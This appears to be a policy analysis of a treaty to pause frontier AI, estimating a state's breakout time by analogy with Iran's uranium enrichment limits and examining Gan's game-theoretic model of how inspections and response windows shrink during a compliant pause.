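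The draft treaty responds to the danger of an AI system that nobody can control. Such a system would be harmful whatever models other states had. A leading developer might recognise the problem and refuse to deploy its model, but as Pilz and colleagues observe, falling costs would still let a growing number of developers build such a system, which raises the chance that one eventually does.

### Ceilings, lock-in and defence

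A lead is worth less when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model brings little benefit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best one today has almost no advantage over a cheap one. If recognising ships in satellite photographs has a similar ceiling, a state that matches an old frontier recovers nearly everything it gave up in that field, even if its rivals kept advancing. But Pilz and colleagues cite research that found a hard technical limit only in a simplified experiment and concluded that most AI applications are far from one. A ceiling also matters less in direct competition, where a tiny edge can still decide who wins.

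A state that regains equal technical ability may still not recover what it lost in commercial markets. Early companies can build their models into products people already use, which makes it harder for customers to switch, and can spread their expenses over more customers. Pilz and colleagues describe these as winner-takes-all effects, citing Google's addition of its chatbot to its search engine and office software. If a country's companies stayed out for five years, they could match the leaders' models and still have few customers.

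If some states continue developing frontier AI, their stronger models may protect other states against attacks that use weaker ones. A company with the best model can look for software flaws before models that match the old frontier become cheap enough for attackers to train. Even near a performance ceiling, the company can run more copies than a small attacker can. This advantage lasts only as long as the company keeps its lead, and defenders have to use it. To do so, they may need permission to enter sensitive networks or to let an AI system act without human approval, which creates its own risks.

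AI helps defenders less in biology. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A better model shortens the design work but leaves most of the later work to be done.

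Under a global halt, nobody builds stronger models, so defenders lose their head start and rivals do not pull further ahead. A state that breaks out of the halt can then recover military and commercial advantages that would be out of reach if others kept advancing. The objection that old capabilities lose their value is therefore weakest under the kind of agreement the draft treaty proposes.

### Automated AI research

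The ability to automate AI research is a fixed capability level that may lead to higher ones. AI systems that do researchers' work can improve their successors, which then do the work better or in greater numbers. Chan and colleagues call this loop an "intelligence explosion" when it compresses years of progress into months or less. They estimate that one leading developer's computing could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing to run as today's systems.

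Such a system would weaken a treaty that limits training. Barnett warns that models able to automate research could rapidly improve methods just by running, so no forbidden training run would be needed until the new methods were ready. Restrictions on human researchers would also be much less effective. He therefore considers such a model catastrophically dangerous even if it could not cause great harm directly.

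After a global halt below this level, the first state to reach it might move well ahead of its rivals. But if only one state stopped and its rivals continued, they probably reached the level earlier and have more chips to exploit it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way. After regaining the old level, the renouncing state would then improve quickly but still fall further behind.

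All of this depends on whether the loop can sustain itself. Each improvement adds to the supply of automated research, but further improvements become harder to find. Researchers summarise this balance in a number, r, with progress accelerating if r is above 1 and fading if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, then within roughly a year and a half, what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

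Tadepalli divides the condition in two. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will hold up the rest. It must also do its own tasks with less and less computing, or a fixed stock of chips will spread ever more thinly across them. He expresses each requirement as a ratio that has to exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

where 0.92 is his pooled efficiency gain of 2.5× a year and 0.86 the growth in research staff, about 2.4× a year, both in natural logarithms. His central estimate for the share of tasks is a more comfortable 3.45. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, and the efficiency ratio is so close to 1 that a small error in either growth rate would change the answer.

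*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough in the period it examined. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI in 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Their figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average over more than a year is weak evidence about the newest models.

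An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. Programs can check their own progress in coding and mathematics, but work in biology often has to wait for laboratory results. A state might therefore move far ahead in cyberattack before it gained much in fields that depend on physical experiments.

### Whether limited compute would hold it back

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They combined research computing K and labour L, human or automated, into total research effort:

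F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of computing, and σ measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. If σ is above 1, a large enough supply of researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits research effort, however many AI researchers a developer runs.

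Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But experiments near the frontier become more expensive as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing with the number of such experiments a company could afford, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

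The two results point in opposite directions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The data include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, that assumption was badly wrong for at least that company in that year.

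Researchers also disagree about whether limits on computing can be overcome. Computing came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that more hardware would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. Two thought telling good ideas from bad ones was the harder problem, which would make testing more important.

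How much a state regains by matching an old frontier depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and that better research might extend this. Time is also a limit, because a frontier training run can take three months or more and adding researchers does not necessarily shorten it, although developers can improve an existing model without starting again.

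If experiments near the frontier turn out to be necessary, a state with few chips would gain much less from automated research, because it could run the automated researchers but not test enough of their ideas. But the draft treaty leaves large numbers of chips in monitored data centres, so a major power that broke out of the treaty could have both the automated researchers and the computing power for their experiments.

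## Calculating breakout time as costs fall

A state that leaves an agreement still needs time to train a model, even if it has kept its chips and engineers. Governments have estimated a similar delay before. In the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials framed their goals in terms of breakout time, which meant the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

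### How to calculate breakout time for uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the proportion in stages by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU) and rate each centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. That corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, so

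breakout time in years = (28 × s) / (n × w)

where s is the SWU needed for each kilogram of 90% uranium, n is the number of centrifuges and w is the SWU each one delivers in a year.

The stockpile lowers s because partly enriched uranium needs less further work. According to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 170 SWU to make from natural uranium, 63 from uranium at 3.67% and fewer than 18 from uranium at 19.75%. The institute rates the IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, at about 1 SWU a year, and the newer IR-2m and IR-4 at 3 to 5. The table applies these figures to 5,060 machines, the number the deal allowed Iran to use, and assumes flawless operation and enough starting material.

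| Starting material | 5,060 IR-1s (1 SWU each) | 5,060 newer machines (4 SWU each) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 11 months | 12 weeks |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 4 months | 32 days |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 36 days | 9 days |

### Why the deal restricted better centrifuges

According to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the framework agreed in April 2015, Iran then had about 19,000 installed centrifuges, some 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium and a breakout time of two to three months. The framework aimed to extend that time to at least a year for at least ten years. It cut the number of installed centrifuges to 6,104, of which 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium, and the stockpile to 300 kg enriched to 3.67%. A stockpile that small was not enough for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start largely from natural uranium.

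Iran could keep the surplus centrifuges in monitored storage. Critics objected that Iran would bring them back into use, but Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* points out that installing and balancing thousands of them takes considerable time, and that the official estimate allowed for this.

A limit on the number of centrifuges would have failed if Iran had replaced its IR-1s with better ones. The framework therefore barred Iran from enriching uranium with any of its newer models for ten years and limited research on them. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that cutting breakout time from a year to four weeks would take 13 times the permitted capacity. That is about 66,000 IR-1s, but only about 16,000 centrifuges rated at 4 SWU.

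The Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* therefore urged negotiators to specify total enrichment capacity in the final deal. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that the parties agreed on limits that would hold Iran's total capacity steady in years 11 to 13, when it could begin deploying advanced machines. In the formula, this meant n had to fall as w rose.

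Even the deal's supporters expected this protection to weaken. President Obama said in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges would have cut the breakout time "almost down to zero". The State Department said he had misspoken. In a later interview, reported in GBH's *Obama* (2015), he said the time would shrink back to "a matter of months" and defended the deal as a way to gain time.

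### From a year to a week

Breakout time shrank much sooner. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding its limits. By June 2020, estimates of breakout time had fallen to three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that a State Department official put the time at as little as one week in March 2022, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

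Iran had more productive machines and richer starting material. The IAEA estimates that its stockpile includes 440.9 kg of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60%. The inspectors left after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, and the effect of those strikes and further ones in 2026 remains unclear, so the one-week figure applies only to the period before the strikes.

State Department officials also judged that a return to the deal's limits would no longer restore a full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned from running better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* raises the same concern and adds the experience Iran gained by enriching to 60%. Iran could put machines back into storage and dilute its uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. That knowledge is the closest nuclear parallel to better AI methods,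 but Iran acquired most of it by exceeding the deal's limits, whereas a state that has renounced frontier AI can benefit from work published abroad while complying fully.

Iran's breakout time covered only enrichment. To have a bomb, Iran would also have had to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal and build a working device. In 2015 American intelligence expected those other steps to take a year, in parallel with enrichment. In April 2022, when enrichment would have taken only about a week, the State Department still estimated that the other steps would take about a year. A year later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated the total at "several months". Enrichment time, which officials could calculate, had fallen roughly fiftyfold, while the time needed for the other steps had fallen far less, if at all.

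Breakout time also does not measure intent, as the Arms Control Association stresses. In 2025, three years after the one-week estimate, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

### The same calculation for AI

For AI, the work to be done is the training compute, and chips take the place of centrifuges:

T = C₀ / (rᵗ × N × u)

T is the training time. C₀ is the compute needed to reach the renounced capability at signing, r is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since signing. N is the number of chips the state can use, and u is the number of useful operations each performs per second. Better methods reduce the compute a state still needs, just as a stockpile of more highly enriched uranium reduced the enrichment work Iran had left.

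A real training run supplies a value for u. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, each of which performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 41% of its peak speed. The choice of u affects how long a run is estimated to take. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² operations, which implies about 10¹⁵ a second for each chip. At Meta's rate, the same run would take 18 days.

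As an illustration, suppose that the renounced capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP at signing and that the state has 1,000 H100-equivalents. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.9 years. The table shows how long the run would take if the state began later.

| Years since signing | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
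| 0 | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 289 days |
| 2 | 321 days | 29 days |
| 3 | 107 days | 3 days |

Published estimates of r span an even wider range than these two columns. Three years into the agreement, the state would still need almost two years of training if it could use only public methods and these improved at 1.6× a year, the low end of the plausible range.

A downloaded model lowers C₀ directly. If training that model had already used four-fifths of the necessary compute, as was the case with DeepSeek-V3 for DeepSeek-R1, the initial breakout time of 7.9 years would fall to 1.6 even without better methods.

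N is hard to settle because it has to include every chip the state could use for forbidden training after it breaks out, including those in monitored data centres. The draft treaty puts no general cap on the number of chips in these centres. A state with 100,000 H100s in them could finish the example run in 29 days if it started on the day of signing.

Breakout estimates may also need to include small unmonitored clusters, because Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread one training run over many separate clusters. Sixty-three clusters of sixteen H100s, each within the draft's limit, would together have slightly more than the 1,000 chips in the example. He suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent this. The Iranian estimate had a comparable gap because it assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although American officials thought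 Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

### Waiting for better methods

The 7.9 years at signing is also too long because, if methods keep improving elsewhere, a state would finish sooner by waiting and training with better methods than by starting an eight-year run immediately. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates the best balance between waiting and training. Epoch AI later estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile when methods improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year.

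The state in the example has a fixed set of chips, so only the improvement in methods counts. If it waits w years before starting, its total breakout time is

w + T / rʷ

The total time from signing to the end of training is shortest when the run lasts 1/ln r years, provided that T is longer than that. If costs fall 3× a year, that run lasts about 11 months. The state would wait almost two years and then train, finishing 2.9 years after signing instead of the 7.9 years needed if it started training immediately. If costs fall 10× a year, it would wait 15 months, train for five months and finish 1.7 years after signing.

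During the wait, the state does nothing that an inspector could object to. It would finish on the same date whether it secretly decided to break out on the day of signing or only when the waiting period ended. So with costs falling 3× a year, the breakout time in the example is 2.9 years at signing, 1.9 years after one year and 321 days after two. From then on, waiting no longer helps, and the figures in the table apply.

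If restrictions on research kept r close to 1, waiting would gain little, and the original 7.9 years would be a fair estimate.

### Stages that do not shrink at the same rate

Training is only one stage of a breakout. The state also has to gather its engineers, prepare data, run experiments and do the post-training that turns the result into a usable system. If these stages add F years that better methods do not shorten, the total is

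B = F + C₀ / (rᵗ × N × u)

However far the second term falls, B cannot fall below F.

Building a data centre can be one of these stages. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site. This delay protects other states only if the state breaking out has to build, and a state with chips already running in monitored centres can skip that stage. As methods improve, a smaller data centre will be enough, and Finke expects that it could take less time to build.

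A state may take longer to recruit researchers than to acquire chips. Barnett notes that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing, at least until AI systems can do the researchers' work.

Experiments add to the computing and the calendar time a state needs. If its experiments used computing in the same proportion as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024, the state would need ten times the computing in the formula. A follower needs fewer experiments, and with better methods many of them need less computing. But engineers must still interpret each result before they can plan the next test, and the time this takes does not fall in the same way.

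Nobody has measured F for a state breaking out of an AI agreement. If F is six months and methods improve 3× a year, then three years after signing, the example state would need about 290 days in total instead of 107. A year later, it would need about 220 days instead of 36. By then, a further tenfold gain in efficiency would save only about a month.

A state can lower this floor, F, by doing much of the work in advance. It can lawfully collect data, keep its engineers working on permitted models and practise post-training on open-weight ones. Some of the remaining stages can run in parallel with training, just as American intelligence assumed that Iran could design a bomb while producing the fissile material. A state that prepared in these ways might reduce F to weeks without inspectors necessarily finding a violation.

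### How fast a chip limit would have to fall

To keep training time from shrinking, N would have to fall by a factor of r each year. At 3× a year, the limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 333 after one year, 111 after two, 37 after three and 12 after four. The draft lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to look for clusters that the agreement exempts.

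At 10× a year, the state would be down to a single H100 after three years. Barnett thinks compute-based controls are likely to become infeasible at about that point, and gives the example of a dangerous model that someone could train on one consumer graphics card.

A limit on the number of chips, regardless of their speed, would have to fall even faster, because it would also have to offset the 36% yearly gain in chip speed that Rahman found. At the lower rate of improvement in methods, it would have to fall by a factor of about 4.1 a year. The draft avoids this additional reduction by counting H100-equivalents.

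Iran agreed to a one-time cut of about two-thirds in its installed centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. If the cost of reaching a fixed AI capability falls threefold a year, a state trying to hold its breakout time constant would have to give up two-thirds of its remaining chips every year, including those that run permitted models for its hospitals and companies. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that for long. Slower progress in methods would reduce the cuts required, which is the strongest practical argument for the draft's restrictions on research.

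### A proposal to define a pause by its breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met, an online proposal modeled a pause in AI development on the Iran deal's goal of a one-year breakout time. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build gravely dangerous systems. The author counts a system as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself fully autonomously or enable attacks on people with biological weapons.

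The proposal rejects several simpler limits, including a freeze at today's frontier, a ban that starts at the dangerous level, and fixed caps on chips or training compute. A harmless model may still help researchers so much that they are only months from building a dangerous successor. Raising the permitted level leaves inspectors less time to catch a violator, and that time shrinks faster than the gap between the permitted and dangerous levels.

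The planned breakout time is two to three years because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. The aim is an actual breakout time of at least one year, since governments react slowly and the leaders of many organisations meet only annually. A planned three years could turn out to be one, which would be tolerable, but a planned one year could turn out to be only four months. The one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but the case for a wide margin is sound. In the worked example, changing r from 3 to 10 cuts the training time after two years from 321 days to 29.

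Applied in September 2026, the proposal would require reducing existing capabilities. It put fully autonomous self-improvement only one to two years away, so existing models were already above the permitted level. It suggested destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But this would set a state back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the proposal put six to eight months behind. Adding those months to the one to two years gives a breakout time of at most about one and a half to two and a half years, and probably less, because repeating known progress is faster than making it the first time. The parties would also have to restrict chips.

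The author treats more chips and a stronger permitted model as interchangeable to some degree. As a rough example, a pause that allowed GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that allowed the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. How many chips make up for a weaker model is uncertain. In the training formula, halving the chips doubles the time, but research that AI systems do themselves may slow down less. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that ten times the computing would make an AI-driven acceleration about five times as fast. If the same relation holds for smaller changes, halving the chips would lengthen the process by only about 60%.

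This feedback is the main difference from uranium. In the proposal's comparison, having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half, whereas a more capable AI system speeds up work on the next one. A state with a stockpile of 20% enriched uranium is much closer to a bomb than the percentage suggests, because about nine-tenths of the enrichment work is already done, but the stockpile does not make its centrifuges run faster. A state that breaks out with capable AI models raises r in the AI formula by using them.

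The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* roughly illustrates how strong the effect could be, using assumed rather than measured inputs. In the model, a leading developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second about three, partly because the developer's computing keeps growing. If a state had the same resources and its breakout time had to be two years, it could not be allowed even AI that automates machine-learning engineering.

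A breakout time for AI will also be harder to agree on than one for uranium. Negotiators with Iran had an accepted figure for how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and the United States reportedly ran its own IR-1 centrifuges to check its assumptions about their output. Nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous AI system needs, and fully testing the calculation would mean building the system that the pause is supposed to prevent.

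## How a compliant pause shortens the time to respond

A long breakout time protects other states only if they notice the breakout and respond before it gives a decisive result. The response window is the time in which they can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this window changes when two countries pause AI development together and neither cheats. Both keep building data centres during the pause, so each month of compliance leaves them able to break out faster. In Gan's main example, after about a year and a half, the inspections needed to hold the agreement together cost more than they are worth.

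### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

The capability gap, G, measures how far the leading country's AI is ahead of the follower's on a single scale. The follower's own research moves it forward at speed a. It also gains from diffusion, meaning whatever it learns or copies from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks at the rate

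a + δG

Own research contributes the same amount every month, but diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to copy. After t months the remaining gap is

(G + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time, the number of months for which the leader could stand still and remain ahead:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

The ratio δG/a compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research when the halt begins. A high ratio means that most of the follower's progress was coming from diffusion, which will soon run out.

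Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the formula implies that diffusion had been supplying about 80% of the follower's speed. At its original speed, the follower would catch up in six months. Instead, it closes about 70% of the gap in that time, slows to less than half its original speed, and needs another six months to close the rest.

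The measured lags of three to seven months for open-weight models are raw leads of this kind. If diffusion does fade, open models would need longer than that to match a frontier that had stopped advancing.

Nobody has measured the 80%. A four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. The fading is also an assumption, and it would fail if a follower stole the leader's weights, which would close the whole gap at once. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against theft by a state.

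### The same gap with more compute behind it

The formula above holds the follower's research speed constant, but Gan lets it rise in the main example. There, compute doubles every six months in both countries and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's research speed at a given capability level doubles every year. More capable models also speed up research. Gan sets the remaining numbers so that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

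Suppose both countries comply for a year and the follower then breaks out in secret. The capability gap is the same as on the first day, but the follower has four times the compute and needs only 8.61 months to close it. After two years of compliance, it needs 5.74 months. By then its own research is four times as fast but diffusion is no faster, so the catch-up time has fallen by about half rather than three-quarters. When Gan removes diffusion and lets the follower keep pace through its own research alone, the catch-up time falls by 72% in two years.

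An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change during those two years. A fixed deadline for detecting violations would also become too long. If the parties promised at the start to detect any breakout within a year, inspectors who found one after ten months would have met the deadline. But if that breakout had begun a year into the pause, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

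The response window is shorter than the catch-up time if the leader needs time to restart its programme. Gan sets this restart delay to zero in the main example, which is optimistic for a government that has kept its laboratories paused for a year or more.

### The price of deterrence

Gan adds a game to find out when the shorter window becomes a problem. Each government chooses whether to pause or advance. A country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and the two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

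| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

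Inspections change this if they find a secret advance often enough. Let m be the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance that the cheating goes unnoticed throughout the window is e^(−mw). If inspectors do find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets the payoff of a race, 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing, at 1.0, beats waiting, at 0.6. A country therefore complies if

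2.5 ≥ 3.2 e^(−mw) + 1.0 (1 − e^(−mw))

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to resist that temptation.

With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating, even though inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation and would catch only 32% of violations in time. This is because a successful breakout gains a country 0.7, while a failed one loses it 1.5. But a government may care about more than whether cheating is worthwhile on average, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

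The countries also have to be willing to pay. In the example, monitoring costs each of them 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The two conditions meet when the window is

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

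| Months of compliance | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but a country would be left with 0.70 after paying for them, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not assured, because a country that expects the other to race does best by racing too, even with inspections in place.

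### What brings the date forward or pushes it back

If the cost of monitoring doubles, the agreement cannot start. If it halves, the agreement remains workable until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last workable month |
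|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | 12.0 | never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | 6.89 | 4.4 | never |

The fifth row assumes that the agreement obliges the follower to match the leader's AI safety research, and that inspectors can verify this. With a 36-month pause in Gan's simulation, that commitment lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10%, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to break out and will pay more for monitoring. The extra months disappear if verifying the safety research makes monitoring more than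 about a quarter more expensive.

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months because it relies entirely on its own research, which does not fade. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement begin in this case, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months before the time to respond became too short again.

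Between countries with equally capable AI, the catch-up time is zero, since any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. The agreement can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation is possible until month 12.4 if a breakout has to gain as much ground as the first 12 months of full-speed development, but it is never possible if six months' worth is enough. This is awkward for diplomacy because governments tend to regard parity as the fair basis for an agreement, while in this model a clear leader gives both sides more time.

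### How much the date depends on its inputs

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and that the calibration is a scenario, not an estimate, so the date is fragile. The game uses catastrophe risks of 10% to 40%, but the scenario that supplies the rest of its numbers puts the risk at 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. With the scenario's risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

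A lower risk of catastrophe also shortens it. In a version where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, avoiding a race is worth less, and the countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after 0.1 months. An agreement in this model thus needs governments that fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would leave a violation unanswered.

Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader, although the leader's compute grows too. If instead 12 months' worth of full-speed progress would make the leader's breakout decisive, the follower's window shrinks faster than the leader's, and the last workable month moves from 18.9 to 12.4.

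It is unclear what "decisive" means, even for the follower. In the game, the leader loses when the follower passes the leader's halted AI. But Gan also simulates a follower that breaks out on the first day while the leader waits for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The 6.89-month threshold therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for a cyberattack or to disable the leader's data centres.

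The finding that catch-up time shrinks is much more robust than the estimate of the last workable month. Catch-up time falls whenever the follower's compute grows and the gap stays fixed, whatever the payoffs are. Doubling the assumed length of full-speed development from 18 to 36 months moves the last workable month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

### Adding better methods

In Gan's model, compliant countries stop all research that would make their AI more capable, so only compute shortens the time to respond. This assumption is optimistic. The AI Futures Project expects that even if companies had to use all their chips to serve customers, people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data for later. Safety research can also produce better methods, and laboratories in countries outside the agreement would continue to publish.

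Compute in the main example grows 4× a year. If methods also improved 3× a year, and a breakout could use them as if they were extra compute, then by a rough calculation effective compute would grow 12× a year. Gan tried a slightly faster case, with compute doubling every three months, or 16× a year, and the last workable month fell from 18.9 to 10.9. If methods improved 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, effective compute would grow 40× a year and the agreement would expire even sooner.

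Training time in the simpler breakout formula falls in direct proportion to such gains. Gan's catch-up time falls more slowly because research speed rises only with the square root of compute and diffusion does not speed up. A government using the simpler formula would expect its time to respond to shrink faster than Gan's model implies.

### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

Gan proposes the model as a test for Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. The plan would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

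A five-year pause is more than three times as long as 18.9 months, but that comparison ignores how slowly compute would grow under Plan A. The plan's supplement, which Forethought quotes, has the world's compute growing only about 1.3× to 2× a year from 2034 to 2040 (0.1 to 0.3 powers of ten). In Gan's main example, the window becomes too short once compute has grown about ninefold. At Plan A's rates, that would take roughly three to nine years, so the agreement might last for most or all of the pause.

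Other features of the plan would shorten the window from the start. Countries in Gan's model pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas under Plan A they pause at a level where, in Gan's calibration, the same compute produces research ten times as fast. The plan also makes the rivals more alike by making all AI research public and raising China's compute from a tenth of America's to more than half. Gan does not rerun the model for these conditions, but an agreement leaves the least time to respond when breakout is faster and the rivals are closer.

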